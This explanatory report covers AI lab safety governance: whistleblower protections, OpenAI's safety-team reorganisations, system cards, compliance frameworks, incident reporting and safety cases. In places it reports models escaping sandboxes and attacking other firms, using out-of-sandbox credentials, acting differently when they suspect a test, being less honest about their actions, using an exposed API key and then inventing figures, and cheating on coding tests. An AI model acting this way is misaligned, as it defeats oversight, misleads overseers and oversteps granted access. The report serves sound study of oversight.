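A board can only reverse a decision it knows about, and employees may be the first to see that a report to the board is wrong. Anthropic's scaling policy lets staff report possible breaches anonymously or under their own names. They can choose among recipients, including the Responsible Scaling Officer and at least one executive who does not report to that officer. If the complaint is about the officer, one recipient must be a board member. The company promises to investigate promptly, protect the reporter from retaliation and update the board every quarter on all reports, including those it could not substantiate. Substantiated reports involving a material safety risk go to the board immediately.

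In February 2026 Anthropic expanded the reporting channels and added a way to ask informally whether something might be a breach (Anthropic, 2026). This helps employees who notice something odd but do not want to accuse a colleague. At least 200 employees also receive the unredacted Risk Report, so many people could recognise a misleading passage. However, the channel covers only breaches of the policy, not releases that follow the policy but are still a mistake.

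Employees also need to be free to speak after they leave. In May 2024 Vox reported that departing OpenAI staff risked losing equity they had already earned if they refused to sign agreements not to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the practice after the report. Anthropic's policy now rules out non-disparagement terms that would stop current or former employees from publicly raising safety concerns or revealing that such terms exist.

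California's SB 53 turned part of this into law by protecting employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They are protected when they report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company, if they reasonably believe that the developer has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. An employee who sues over retaliation must first show that the report contributed to it. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way without the report. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give the person who reported monthly updates on the investigation, and brief directors and officers every quarter.

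SB 53's whistleblower protections may not cover a contractor or a product engineer who happens to find a problem. California's general whistleblower law protects employees more broadly when they report a breach of the law. Since SB 53 makes it illegal for a large developer to ignore its own safety framework, the engineer could probably rely on the general law when reporting a skipped test. Neither law gives much protection to someone who goes straight to a newspaper.

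The EU's whistleblower directive, which has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2, 2026, goes further. It protects contractors, former staff and job applicants as well as employees, and in limited circumstances people who go public. The EU's AI Office also has its own channel for confidential tips. Anthropic's stock market listing gives its employees another protection, because American law bars public companies from punishing employees who report suspected fraud against shareholders. A knowingly false claim about safety in a prospectus could count as such fraud if it mattered to investors.

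### Are advisory bodies toothless?

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a set of company ratings from an advocacy group, recommends that OpenAI remove leadership's ability to override the Safety Advisory Group. A panel that can only advise will be overruled when following its advice would hurt the business enough, which is when the advice most needs protection. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's leaders acknowledged this pressure, describing this autumn's training pause as a choice that put them at a competitive disadvantage, made without knowing whether other labs applied comparable standards.

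One argument against giving a panel a veto is that somebody has to be accountable for the decision. An executive could push a weak case through and afterwards point to the panel's approval. An executive who appoints the panel could also fill it with agreeable people, so the veto would make the process look more respectable without making it more independent. Courts and regulators also need a party to hold responsible. In November, California sued OpenAI as a company over what the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called a "loss of control" in some 80 incidents. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes Bonta's allegation that OpenAI's culture "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". Executives do sometimes choose caution, as the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic's six-week delay to new pretraining show.

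However, accountability after the event is less useful when the harm is irreversible, and it depends on somebody noticing the decision, which OpenAI's history suggests does not always happen. In March 2025, Keach Hagey reported in the Wall Street Journal that Sam Altman, before his brief removal as chief executive, had told directors that a joint safety board with Microsoft had approved three contested additions to GPT-4. One director, Helen Toner, asked for the documents and found that only one addition had been approved. Microsoft had also tested the unreleased model in India without the safety board's approval, and nobody had told OpenAI's directors.

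Giving the panel a veto would not have helped in the Indian case, because nobody consulted it. Advice has some force if executives must obtain it before launch, answer it in writing and send both documents to directors who can still stop the release. Anthropic sends internal criticism to its board and trust, but normally after the decision. OpenAI's committee can halt a launch, and it could use that power much more easily if it automatically received a copy of every rejected recommendation.

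A compromise would be to let the panel delay a release for a short fixed period, long enough for the board's safety committee to hear both sides. The executive would remain responsible for the decision, but would have to wait a few days and talk to directors before overruling the panel. Control Room suggests a way to keep people from skipping this step. OpenAI's software already won't run an agent job without an approved safety case, and its product servers could likewise block a new model until the advisory group's review was on file.

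## Should safety staff work inside the research division or apart from it?

A developer can place safety staff in the research division, beside the people who train the models, or in a separate department that reports to the chief executive or the board. This choice affects what the staff know and what they are willing to write in a safety review.

### What each design is good for

Safety staff in the research division learn about problems while they are still easy to fix. If a researcher notices halfway through training that a model has started to cheat on its coding tests, someone on the same team can change the reward that day. A reviewer in another department who receives the finished model two weeks before launch can ask for a filter or a delay, but will struggle to get a new training run.

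Some faults also appear only in daily use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that staff found while trying a model built for long tasks, and that the company's standard tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring that follows a whole task, and then restored limited access. A separate safety department would have depended on those staff to report the failures.

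Safety staff outside the research division can say no without answering to the people whose work they judge. An embedded evaluator may soften a result without being ordered to, knowing that the manager who needs the model finished by March also writes the evaluator's performance review. But separate staff know less about the project. They depend on the researchers to explain how the model was trained and to hand over the right version, and skilled engineers may not want a job that consists of checking other people's work.

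The choice is easier once a company distinguishes making a model safer from judging whether it is safe enough. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests requires access to the training process and gains little from independence. Independence matters when deciding whether the refusals are good enough, which is why different people do that check under the three lines model. Much of the argument about OpenAI is about whether one executive should run both kinds of work.

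### OpenAI's teams, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out, within four years, how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the team. OpenAI promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then, but Fortune (2024) reported that the team did not receive the promised share. Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the work into its other research teams. Leike complained publicly that safety had come second to products. In *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*, Morris (2024) reported that within weeks the company announced the Safety and Security Committee, which Sam Altman, the chief executive, was initially to lead.

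Superalignment was a research team, so its failure is evidence against placing safety staff inside the research division, or at least against doing so without a protected budget. The team had expertise and a famous leader, but it still had to compete for chips with the groups building the next product.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that about half of the roughly 30 people working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches people at most tasks) had left by August 2024. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and its scientific approach to risk.

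OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, led by Miles Brundage, advised the company on how prepared it and the rest of the world were for artificial general intelligence. Brundage left in October 2024, saying that neither OpenAI nor any other leading lab was ready, and OpenAI moved the remaining staff to other teams. The team had no power over releases, so closing it removed a source of internal criticism but did not change the release procedure.

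Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that OpenAI closed a third group in February 2026. OpenAI had created Mission Alignment in September 2024 to promote its stated mission of making AGI benefit everyone. The team's seven employees moved to other teams, and its leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist". The team's work was much closer to communication than to testing models, so its closure is probably weak evidence of how carefully OpenAI checks them, although Gizmodo treats the team as Superalignment's successor.

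The Preparedness team, which forecast and measured catastrophic risks, kept its name longer, but its leaders changed. Reuters' *OpenAI assigns new project to AI safety leader Madry in revamp* covers the first change, in July 2024, when Altman moved Aleksander Madry to a research project and gave the team to Joaquin Quiñonero Candela and Lilian Weng. Weng left the company that November, and Candela had given up the role by April 2025. In December 2025, OpenAI advertised for a new head of preparedness, a post that SiliconANGLE (2025) placed inside the Safety Systems organisation. So Preparedness was already part of a larger safety group before the disputed events of 2026.

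Departures alone are weak evidence that a company neglects safety. Experienced safety researchers can command high pay, and several of those who left OpenAI went to do similar work at Anthropic. In its timeline of the exits, Gizmodo cautions that there is no direct evidence that OpenAI was cutting safety checks to speed up its products. The closure of the Superalignment and AGI Readiness teams when their leaders left is stronger evidence, because a company keeps a department it cannot operate without, such as finance, when its director resigns.

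OpenAI still had about 200 people working on safety in May 2026, according to Zico Kolter, the chair of its Safety and Security Committee, who gave the figure during Elon Musk's court case against Altman (The Verge, *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI*). Kolter listed separate groups for safeguards, preparedness, alignment, model policy and investigations, and said other teams had taken over some of the closed teams' research. The Information had put the whole company at roughly 4,500 employees in March, so about one in 22 worked on safety.

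### Safety moves under a research executive

In March 2026, The Information reported that Altman had given up direct oversight of the safety and security teams to focus on raising capital, supply chains and data centres. Four months later OpenAI merged its safety and research organisations. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, the head of alignment, who became vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left, and Saachi Jain became interim head, reporting to Glaese.

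Chen's reason was that OpenAI was training models more often and releasing them faster. As a result, Chen wrote in the memo, "we have bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before" (quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026)). Chen also said that integration would give safety staff an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models, products and launches. That is a good argument for embedding the people who build safeguards, but a much weaker one for putting the people who judge those safeguards under the same executive.

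Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, counts this as the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research lead. Reorganising is itself disruptive, whichever design the company chooses. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) cites a Wired report that the teams overseeing alignment for the most powerful models were in a messy reorganisation just as OpenAI found that its models had escaped their sandboxes and attacked other companies' systems. Achiam and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, also left in July, and the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, followed in August.

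OpenAI still acted cautiously after the merger. About a month later, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. But its models had already attacked Hugging Face, so the pause was easy to defend. An integrated structure faces a harder test when a safety researcher forecasts a danger that nobody has seen yet and the research executive has a deadline.

The merger may also complicate OpenAI's position under the EU Code of Practice, since an executive in charge of both research and safety cannot be the separate risk monitor that the Code describes. Someone else, perhaps the chief compliance officer, would need to fill that role.

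### Did OpenAI disband the Preparedness team?

In mid-August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after the Hugging Face attack. The company reportedly gave the team's duties to senior staff in existing teams, with separate people responsible for areas such as biological and cyber risk. *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (Dent, 2026) says the report described the change as streamlining before a stock market listing. Nobody appears to have lost a job. Calcalist's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as saying the restructuring would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development".

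OpenAI denies the central claim. A spokesperson told two outlets, in the same words, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and said that OpenAI had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement. All of them report to Jain, whom the statement called "our head of safety". ETV Bharat changed the headline of *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) after the denial. Constantin (2026) added the denial above the original article, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, and noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report and that neither side disputes the division of work by subject.

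Both accounts have different people leading on different risks, and they differ only on whether these people still form one team. OpenAI's statement does not mention a head of preparedness, although Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* reported that one was still on the roster in July. An outsider cannot settle which description is fairer without knowing whether that person still has authority over all these risks.

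The answer matters for risks that span several subjects, such as a model that uses its hacking skills to get out of a test and then hides what it did. If each specialist reports a tolerable result, somebody still has to assess the combined risk. Jain or the Safety Advisory Group could do that. But even if OpenAI's denial is entirely right, the Preparedness staff are not independent of research, because they report to Jain, who reports to Glaese under the July arrangement.

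### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft

None of OpenAI's main rivals keeps all its safety staff apart either. Anthropic's alignment researchers work within its research organisation, and Leike has been one of their leaders since 2024. In 2025, however, the Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous cyber, biological and autonomous abilities, sat on the policy side under the co-founder Jack Clark, so its testers could publish an alarming result without embarrassing their own boss's research programme. Final authority still rests with the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who have usually been close colleagues.

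Google DeepMind places its technical safety researchers in the organisation that trains Gemini and leaves safety judgements to councils of senior staff. Shane Legg, a co-founder and the company's chief AGI scientist, has led the AGI safety council. This division of labour is sensible, though the council members, like the researchers, have a stake in the company's success.

Microsoft has tried both designs. Its Office of Responsible AI, part of the company's legal and corporate affairs group, writes the rules and reviews sensitive uses, while engineers in the product groups build the safeguards. A separate ethics and society team, which had around 30 people in 2020, had only an advisory role, helping designers apply the company's principles. Microsoft moved most of them into product teams in 2022. In March 2023, while rushing to put OpenAI's models into its products, it eliminated the remaining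 handful but kept the Office of Responsible AI, which had formal responsibility for the rules.

### Lessons from Columbia and the 737 MAX

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on February 1, 2003, killing its seven crew, after a piece of foam damaged its left wing during launch. Engineers had asked for images of the wing while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers did not obtain them. NASA had embedded its safety staff without giving them a reason to object, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported in August 2003 that they had attended the relevant meetings but had not challenged the managers' conclusions.

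The board attributed this silence partly to funding. Safety staff depended on the shuttle programme for their money and could not carry out detailed analysis of their own, so cost and schedule pressures could affect their judgement without anybody intending it. NASA had created a separate safety office at headquarters after the Challenger disaster in 1986, but that office had no direct authority over the programme's safety staff. The board recommended giving the office that authority and its own resources. It also recommended setting up an independent technical authority, with no responsibility for cost or schedule, to control the shuttle's technical requirements and any waivers.

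The point about funding applies well to AI, because safety researchers need computing power as much as salaries, and the Superalignment team lacked a secure supply. The technical authority is harder to copy, because NASA had detailed engineering requirements for somebody to defend, whereas an AI developer has a few thresholds that it set itself and its leaders can rewrite.

NASA later settled on a mixed design, in which technical authorities work alongside a programme but get their funding from outside it and can take disagreements to the agency's head through a separate reporting chain. NASA lost no shuttles on the remaining 22 flights, but this is weak evidence that the design worked. At the earlier rate of two losses in 113 flights, the chance of 22 flights without a loss was about two in three.

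Some Boeing employees answered to both the company and its regulator. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some of a manufacturer's employees approve parts of a design on its behalf. The FAA once dealt with these employees directly, but from 2009 Boeing selected and managed them itself. Two 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software that relied on a single sensor pushed their noses down. In September 2020, the Democratic majority staff of the House transportation committee reported that some of these employees had known that a pilot in a test took more than ten seconds to respond to the software, with results the pilot considered catastrophic, and had not told the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

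In October 2019, an international panel of aviation authorities found that the FAA's own engineers knew too little about the 737 MAX's flight-control software to assess it independently, because Boeing had spread the information across separate documents. A separate AI safety department would face the same problem if researchers described each part of a training run accurately but nobody explained how the parts fitted together.

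Boeing's delegated staff had legal authority and a regulator's backing. Most AI evaluators have neither, so they could well face stronger pressure. But early access to the work is more valuable in AI, because a model changes until shortly before release, while an airliner's design is largely settled by the time of certification.

### Mixed designs

These cases suggest that evaluators should sit with the research team but report to somebody outside it. The closest thing to a statistical test comes from banking. A 2012 study by Vincent Aebi, Gabriele Sabato and Markus Schmid found that, during the 2007–2008 crisis, American banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board had better stock returns and returns on equity than those whose officer reported to the chief executive. Better-run banks may have been more likely to choose that reporting line, and a bank's losses are easier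 to measure than a model's danger. Even so, the result fits what happened at NASA and Boeing, and the change would cost little, because an AI developer could leave evaluators where they sit and change only who hires them, promotes them and controls their computing budget.

Pay is harder to fix. A 2024 expert panel, which Congress ordered after the 737 MAX crashes, found that Boeing had made retaliation harder by restructuring its delegated unit, but that managers could still retaliate through salaries and furlough rankings. An AI developer can stop paying evaluators launch bonuses, but it cannot easily remove their interest in the share price. Staff at the leading labs hold large amounts of stock, and OpenAI is preparing for a listing that could value it at up to $1 trillion. Longer vesting periods would help a little, because evaluators would then lose money if a disaster happened two years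 after launch. No evidence from AI developers shows how much difference this makes, and a reporting line outside research probably matters more.

Letting only the board remove a head of safety also has a precedent. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, has said since 2010 that a bank's board should approve the dismissal of its chief risk officer and that the bank should generally disclose it publicly. A rule limited to dismissals would have changed little at OpenAI, where Leike, Brundage and Heidecke resigned and Madry moved to another project. The rule would also have to cover reassigning the head of safety, closing a team and cutting its computing budget. A departing head of safety should meet the board's safety committee without executives present, since people who have resigned have less to lose by being frank.

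## How does a test result become a document for regulators and customers?

Wherever evaluators work within a company, outsiders see their findings only in documents, after colleagues have selected, summarised and sometimes censored them. The system card that Anthropic published with Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026 is a useful example because Anthropic had to judge the model against two danger thresholds, only one of which includes a number. As with earlier releases, Mythos is the version of the model with looser safeguards.

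### From a threat to a written decision

Staff first decide which threats to test for. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company prioritises risks that are plausible, measurable, severe and new, and whose harm would be instant or impossible to undo. Staff then describe each threat precisely enough to test for it. For example, a model reaches Anthropic's CB-2 threshold, which concerns new chemical and biological weapons, if a well-funded team could use it to do work that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. In the footnotes to its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic explains that such a team might have millions of dollars and staff with recent doctorates, that the weapon could do at least as much harm as COVID-19, and that "otherwise" means a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

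Anthropic cannot ask volunteers to build a weapon, so it tests them on safer tasks instead. For Mythos 5.2, 16 participants worked on a problem about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and another 16 on a problem about rare-earth elements. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes the results from the model's card. Thirteen of the first group and 14 of the second said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, a less powerful Anthropic model. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often exaggerated how new its ideas were.

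If 16 hours is two working days, the model made the teams about seven times faster, though that figure depends on the graders' opinion. The low feasibility scores are a better guide to whether the model can replace a rare expert, and Anthropic decided that the model had not reached CB-2. Mowshowitz agrees, but complains that nobody knows what higher number would have changed the decision. Anthropic admits in its policy that it cannot yet specify in advance which evaluations will decide such questions. OpenAI sets score levels in advance for its automated tests, although its final decision is still a judgement. Without a number set in advance, a company can treat each new model as a small improvement on the last and never notice how large the total improvement has become.

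Anthropic considers its threshold for automated AI research crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has plausibly doubled the pace of progress. It decided that Mythos 5.2 did not cross the threshold. Shortly after the release, Mowshowitz pointed to a new METR estimate that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Mowshowitz thinks this rules out any confidence in Anthropic's decision. However, the estimate does not settle the disagreement, because METR's figure was for a newer internal model and Anthropic's policy distinguishes between doubling researchers' productivity and doubling progress.

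Staff then test the safeguards, and the published figures are easy to misread. Fable 5.2's classifiers block most biology research tasks and risky hacking tasks such as writing exploits. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that they blocked about 55% fewer requests in early testing than Fable 5.1's did. This helps customers with harmless requests, but it is not evidence of safety, because a classifier that misses more attacks also blocks fewer requests. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before, but only attempts to break them can show whether that is true.

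Anthropic also tested whether the model would misbehave when it had the chance. It ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, and the model could solve most of them only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. But Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 also said they suspected a test more often than any other recent Claude model did, so they may have behaved better because they expected to be watched. Anthropic says this makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict. It therefore also relies on monitoring during training, records of staff use, outside testing and research into the model's internal workings.

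Finally, the people with authority over the release accept the remaining risk. OpenAI writes down why it considers the risk acceptable and which foreseeable conditions could invalidate that reasoning. Later readers can use these conditions to see when to reopen the decision. For instance, if staff accepted a model on the assumption that it could not browse the internet, they would need to reassess the risk before giving it a browser.

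OpenAI says it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, whereas in September Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 was below CB-2 "with some uncertainty" and treated it as such. The practical difference is smaller than it looks, because reaching CB-2 would mainly oblige Anthropic to extend its existing protections to more uses and advise policymakers on detecting such weapons.

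Some test results never reach a system card. In late September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done, and more likely to go ahead without the user's permission. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes these details from a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. California and the EU require a report when a developer releases a model, so the public learned about these results only because OpenAI chose to discuss them.

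### Which version each reader gets

Staff write up the same evidence for different readers. OpenAI treats its Safety and Security Model Report for the EU as its California transparency report too, and publishes details in a system card. Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report that covers several models together.

| | System card | EU model report | Anthropic's Risk Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main readers | The public, including customers and journalists | The AI Office | The public, Anthropic's staff, its board and its trust |
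| Timing | With each new model | Before release, with updates if the risks change | Every three to six months |
| Models covered | The one being launched | The one being launched | All public models, and internal ones that pose significantly greater risks |
| Content | Test results, safeguards and known faults, including matters unrelated to catastrophe | Why the company considers the systemic risks acceptable, with its evidence | Threats, evidence and safeguards, the overall risk, and whether the benefits justify it |
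| Redactions | The company decides what to leave out, within the law | The AI Office gets the full text unless national security law forbids it | Anthropic discloses each cut in the public version; at least 200 employees see the full text |

System cards are long. The June card for Fable 5 ran to 319 pages, according to Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. A card describes a model at launch, and the company has no routine reason to revisit the card afterwards.

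Risk Reports are better at showing whether earlier judgements held up. In them, Anthropic has to explain where its safeguards differed from those it described last time and which of its published safety goals it missed. It must also review any decisions since the last report to let staff use a riskier internal model, and say whether those decisions still look reasonable.

Anthropic may redact a Risk Report for legal reasons, to protect trade secrets or privacy, or to keep dangerous information from the public. It aims to give a short reason for each redaction. If the redactions prevent readers from judging the report's conclusions, the policy classes the report as "significantly redacted". The report must then have an outside review, but only if it covers a model that Anthropic believes has crossed the automated-research threshold. The disputed judgement about Mythos 5.2 therefore also affects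 whether a significantly redacted report needs outside review.

Customers get the system card along with documents about the company. Anthropic posts independent assessments of its security on its Trust Center site, and says it meets the ISO/IEC 42001 standard for AI management. Customers need to check which version of the model a published score is for. When Fable 5.2 blocks a biology request, the older Opus 5 answers, so a drug company that buys Fable cannot expect Mythos's results on most biology research.

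### Why companies keep two frameworks

Cards and reports use thresholds set by a safety framework, and OpenAI and Anthropic each have two of these frameworks. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on December 19, 2025, less than two weeks before California's SB 53 took effect. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) describes the framework as the first such plan from a major AI company. OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on May 28, 2026.

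| Framework | Status | Main risks covered | Harm it is concerned with |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Voluntary | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Legal | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; loss of control | Includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses |
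| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Voluntary | Chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, automated research | The most severe harms, such as threats to human existence |
| Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework | Legal | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; AI sabotage and loss of control; harmful manipulation | Catastrophic risk as the laws define it |

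The legal frameworks include risks that the companies might not have put in their own. In 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework and said it would handle the risk through usage rules and misuse investigations. The EU Code brought the subject back as harmful manipulation. Anthropic did not mention manipulation when it introduced its compliance framework, but had added it by July 2026.

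The split between voluntary and legally required documents is slightly odd, because the laws grew out of the voluntary ones. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, notes that frameworks like Anthropic's served as a foundation for the rules in California, New York and the EU. Anthropic says it wants its voluntary policy to focus on the catastrophic risks it considers most important, without having to cover every legal duty. OpenAI also keeps the two separate, limiting its governance framework to specific regulatory obligations.

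Liability is probably also a strong reason to keep a separate document, though neither company mentions it. California can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, so a company that used its most ambitious policy as its legal framework could be fined for missing its own targets. A separate legal framework lets the company promise the state only what it is sure to deliver.

This makes the voluntary promises easier to weaken. In February 2026, two months after publishing its compliance framework, Anthropic dropped a promise to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its rivals did. It now separates its own plans from recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot follow alone. It argues that if only careful developers paused, the least careful would set the pace. Anthropic had welcomed SB 53 partly because the law would stop developers from quietly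 abandoning their safety practices. Anthropic made the February change publicly and explained it, but SB 53's duty to follow a framework applies to the compliance framework. A materially false statement about catastrophic risk would be illegal in either the compliance framework or the voluntary policy.

OpenAI's legal framework is a better source on who is responsible for what. OpenAI OpCo LLC, a US company in the group, is responsible for complying with California's law. OpenAI Ireland Limited is the official provider of OpenAI's most advanced models in the EU and is responsible for complying with the Code. Senior staff from several departments can propose changes, but the legal department decides which updates are needed. Material updates go to the board of the Irish company and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation.

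OpenAI checks its model reports every six months, but can skip an update if the model's abilities have not materially changed, if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the EU Code, or if a more capable model is due within a month. The last exception saves work, but customers may keep using the old model long after its successor arrives. The yearly review of the whole framework takes account of new laws, new abilities and incidents elsewhere in the industry. If OpenAI finds that it has not followed the Code, it must write and carry out a plan to correct this.

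A company without a framework can start from METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, which is written for an imaginary developer. It draws mainly on the safety and security chapter of the EU Code, and also on METR's comparison of published frameworks. METR has put the text in the public domain but warns that it may not fully comply with the Code.

### From an incident alert to a report

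Even a good model report can quickly go out of date if the model does something its developer did not expect. OpenAI has an AI Safety Incident Response Plan for such events. The first alert might come from automated monitoring, an employee, a user's complaint, a regulator or a journalist. Staff decide whether the event counts as an AI safety incident, rate its severity and tell the relevant teams. A response team contains the problem and investigates its cause, extent and effects. OpenAI then checks whether any law requires it to report the incident and gathers the information needed for the report.

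This order is awkward when a legal deadline is short. New York's 72-hour reporting period will start once the developer has good reason to think an incident has happened, which may be long before anyone knows the cause. Lawyers therefore need to hear about a serious alert during triage, and the first report to the authorities will often be incomplete.

Most incidents will not meet the narrow legal definitions. On September 16, 2026, OpenAI released *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six reports. The framework sets out a voluntary process for publishing cases of misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from a model's intended goals, instructions or safety limits. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* explains that any employee can flag a case for the safety and alignment teams, who sort cases into three groups. OpenAI aims to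 publish straightforward cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12, but has set no timetable for complex ones.

OpenAI took much longer to publish the first six reports. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* lists when OpenAI discovered the incidents. In one, a model looking up earnings in a California county used an exposed API key, a kind of password for software, without permission. When it still could not find the figures, it made them up. OpenAI discovered this on May 25 and published it 114 days later. It published the most recent case, in which an unreleased model had inserted unrelated instructions into 27 summaries of its work, 38 days after discovering it. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* dates another, in which a model uploaded a file to the internet, to October 2025.

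Publishing reports within 12 business days would be a large improvement, but the most serious incidents are likely to be the complex ones, which have no deadline. OpenAI's senior safety and alignment leaders decide what to investigate, so the reports are not a neutral sample. OpenAI warns against using them to estimate how often its models misbehave.

Incidents also change the documents that describe a model. OpenAI may have to update a model report after a serious incident, or if further training or connecting the model to other OpenAI systems makes it riskier. In its September card, Anthropic said it had raised its estimate of the risk from misbehaving models because of recent disclosures about how models had acted in cybersecurity tests. A model's risk rating can therefore change within a few months, so customers should check for a newer Risk Report before relying on the card.

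### Safety cases

Developers report many results in a system card and often leave readers to work out how they fit together. A safety case starts with a claim, for instance that a model is safe enough for the company's own staff to use, and connects each part of that claim to evidence. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that safety-critical industries have historically used safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that frontier developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy, but it does not ask this of companies that only build products on someone else's model.

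In 2024 Anthropic adopted the UK AI Safety Institute's definition of a safety case, which is an argument that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. A safety case for a model that summarises files on a closed network would not cover the same model with a web browser. Anthropic published sketches of safety cases that year and said a full one could run to hundreds of pages. Ideally, a full case would put an upper limit on the probability of a catastrophe.

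Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) is structured like a safety case. Its section on misaligned models consists of eight claims, each with supporting evidence, followed by a list of limitations and Claude's own review of the assessment. One claim is that the models are "very unlikely" to have severe hidden faults that affect their behaviour everywhere. Another is that if they did, Anthropic's precautions would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. This structure makes it easy to see that the argument's weak point is its heavy dependence on the first of these claims, since the limitations include the possibility that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. The wording also leaves unclear whether "very unlikely" means one in 20 or one in 1,000, which makes a great difference.

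OpenAI's guidelines of September 28, 2026 are more about how to produce a safety case than what it should contain. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI ability brings unplanned complexity. The guidelines call for written dissents, including pre-mortems, in which staff imagine that a training run has gone badly and explain why. They also cover audits, remaining risks, and incident investigations, with the findings made public.

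IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports OpenAI's recommendation that several senior leaders review each safety case and that any of them be able to veto the training run. The leaders in charge of the run would also answer for the quality of the case in their performance reviews. That would give them a personal reason to take the document seriously, though it could also discourage them from admitting doubts in writing. OpenAI also recommends storing records of what AI agents did in a form that nobody can alter, so that investigators can check a safety case against them.

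Mowshowitz thinks doing all of this would put developers far ahead of where they are, but would still not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. One worry is that a list of known risks can look complete when the most dangerous one is missing. Mowshowitz would also count any attempt at misbehaviour as an incident, even if a safeguard stopped it or the model gave up, so that investigators see near misses as well as failures.

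According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning and don't cover use by OpenAI's staff and customers. A bank that buys the finished model would need a different argument, covering its own staff, data and connected software, and only the bank could supply some of the evidence.

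## Who outside the firm checks the evidence?

System cards, model reports and safety cases begin as the developer's own account of its model. Third-party evaluators check parts of that account by testing the model or reviewing the developer's safety evidence. SOC 2 auditors and ISO certifiers instead look at how the company manages itself.

| Kind of check | What it can see | Who pays | What it may publish | Can it stop a release? |
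|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracted evaluators, such as METR, Apollo Research and private red-team firms | The model, sometimes with fewer safeguards or with its reasoning visible, and whatever else the developer shares | Usually the developer; METR relies on donations | Findings, within a confidentiality agreement | No |
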